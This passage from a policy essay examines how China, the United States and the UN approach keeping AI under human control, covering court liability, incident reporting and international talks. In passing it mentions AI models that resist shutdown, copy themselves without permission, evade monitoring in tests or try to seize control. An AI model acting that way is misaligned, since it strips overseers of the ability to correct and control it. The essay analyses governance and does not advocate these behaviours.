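Some harm is too great for compensation to repair, so governments also discuss how to keep AI under human control. On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for constantly improving measures to prevent loss of control.

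The Supreme People's Court took up this language seven weeks later. Its press release on the 2026 Opinions quotes Xi's passage on loss of control, and in Article 1 the court asks judges to help make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The texts do not explain how this relates to legal status, but if AI is a tool, the law can hold whoever makes, supplies or uses it responsible for losing control of it.

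China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, puts part of this policy into statute. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the new Article 20, under which the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and security supervision. The translation accompanies an article by Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, who stresses that the law treats AI neither as a mere danger to contain nor as a field exempt from regulation. The paragraph summarized here sets tasks for the state and does not order developers to keep their models under control, so someone like Gao could not base a claim on it alone.

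The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator, is more specific. It adds preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. The first version, from 2024, had already described how AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The second distinguishes between risks inherent in the technology, risks that arise from its use, and wider, secondary effects. Xi's speech similarly distinguishes between "inherent and secondary" risks. The framework is not binding, but a judge could consult it to decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken.

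The meaning of "control" in these documents is less clear. In the DigiChina discussion, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin points out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She regards Xi's mention of losing control of AI as new, but does not think it proves that Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern with alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. She thought an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal suggested a wider idea of preserving human judgement and power.

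Because of this ambiguity, the United States and China might sign the same treaty clause on human control but understand it differently. The United States might have in mind a model that resists being switched off, while China might also have in mind a chatbot that produces forbidden political content. China's 2023 regulation already requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A useful clause would have to name actions, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission, and say who must stop them.

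### What courts can add

Courts can give companies a practical reason to keep control, because judges can order developers and car companies to hand over records and can hold an unjustified refusal against them. Zhao concludes that records of how a company built its model may become important in litigation as well as for compliance. Engineers can also use logs kept for lawsuits to learn why a system went wrong.

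How well liability deters companies depends on what they stand to lose. The published Chinese awards against AI providers are tiny, and Baidu only had to write a letter. A serious accident, however, could cost more than the company owns, and damages beyond its total assets add no further deterrence. Liability therefore works best for moderate harms that can happen often, such as car crashes, and worst for the disasters people usually mean when they talk about losing control.

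Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. They can sometimes act before harm is done, since Article 8 of the Opinions allows urgent orders and Article 1167 of the Civil Code lets people whose safety is in danger demand that whoever is responsible remove the danger. But the claimant has to know about the danger. If a developer's tests show that an unreleased model tries to evade monitoring, people outside the company who don't know the results can't sue to stop the release. A regulator with access to the tests could act, and a law requiring tests by outsiders could also reveal the danger.

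Courts offer little remedy for harm by state bodies. People in China can challenge many government decisions under the Administrative Litigation Law, but not state acts in defence and foreign affairs. Foreign governments usually have immunity in each other's courts, with exceptions. The American exception for injuries on US territory does not cover libel, so if a Chinese ministry's chatbot had accused Gao, a California court would probably have had to dismiss her claim.

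The gap is widest in war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI must not become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over that decision. Their affirmation is probably the clearest joint statement by China and the United States on human control of AI, but it is a political commitment that no court can enforce.

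### Where the international talks stand

China has put much of its effort into a new organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and its headquarters are in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its stated aims are international cooperation on AI and AI governance. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and that WAICO is outside the UN system. Eight more countries soon joined, but WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

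The next day, the conference released an action plan on AI ethics, prepared with guidance from China's industry ministry. Under the plan, countries should govern AI throughout its life cycle and match their precautions to the level of risk, but each is to act "in light of their national conditions" (Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026)). That condition lets every government keep its existing liability rules. The plan comes closest to accountability in how China intends to carry it out, which includes encouraging companies along the supply chain to clarify the limits of their rights and responsibilities (Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026)). A model's developer and the companies that use it could do that by contract, without a treaty.

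China and the United States held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first round under their trade consultations followed in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two sides agreed on further talks by November and a communication channel for incidents.

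The U.S. and Chinese accounts use different names for the subject. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions only artificial intelligence. The difference may be stylistic, but a treaty would have to define which systems it covers.

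The visit began 16 days after China's highest court published its Opinions, which is consistent with speculation on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor that the court timed the publication for the visit. But the drafting group dates from 2025, so the visit could explain the publication date much better than the content. Neither government mentioned courts or liability in its announcement after the summit.

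Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents with its models. Public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The shared rule that companies are responsible for their systems could be useful in agreements between states. A government can warn another about an incident only if it knows about it, and the company usually knows first. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, most of them within four hours. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there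 is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The two rules cover different events, and California's is only a state law, but negotiators could bring the definitions and deadlines closer together without agreeing on fault, damages or authorship.

Guterres made a broader proposal at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November. He asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's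 *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres told the Security Council the next day that accountability had to extend to the companies that build AI, and compared them to the makers of aircraft and medicines.

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but China, the United States, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Unusually, companies signed the agreement too, so the parties that would have to do the testing made the promise themselves, though nobody can sue them for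 breaking it.

### Hopes and doubts

In the DigiChina discussion, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Beijing paid less attention to the safety of its most general models while they lagged behind American ones, and has more reason to engage now that they are catching up. She thinks AI safety may be one of the few areas where Chinese and American interests begin to overlap. Fudan University's centre on AI governance is more optimistic, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation promising in its assessment of the May summit (Fudan University, 2026).

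Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China is more sceptical about the new organisation, WAICO. She sees it as a way to compete with the United States over global rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thinks China's earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been especially successful, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in this one. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. For example, she cannot imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project to build its own language model, which is partly meant to reduce dependence on Chinese data.

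The September summit gives both sides some support. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that it produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions the leaders left unresolved. That competition is the main reason for doubt, because a government that fears falling behind will hesitate to show a rival its companies' test results or training records.

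Lu's optimism is more convincing for incident alerts than for liability. Both governments benefit from a warning that a model has escaped its developer's control, however their courts treat fault, and either can send one without disclosing its companies' files. A common liability rule would require one of them to change its law for the benefit of claimants abroad, and neither has shown any sign of wanting to. Lu also notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on general models, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on them. Until both governments impose specific requirements on their own developers, they will have few duties to write into a treaty.
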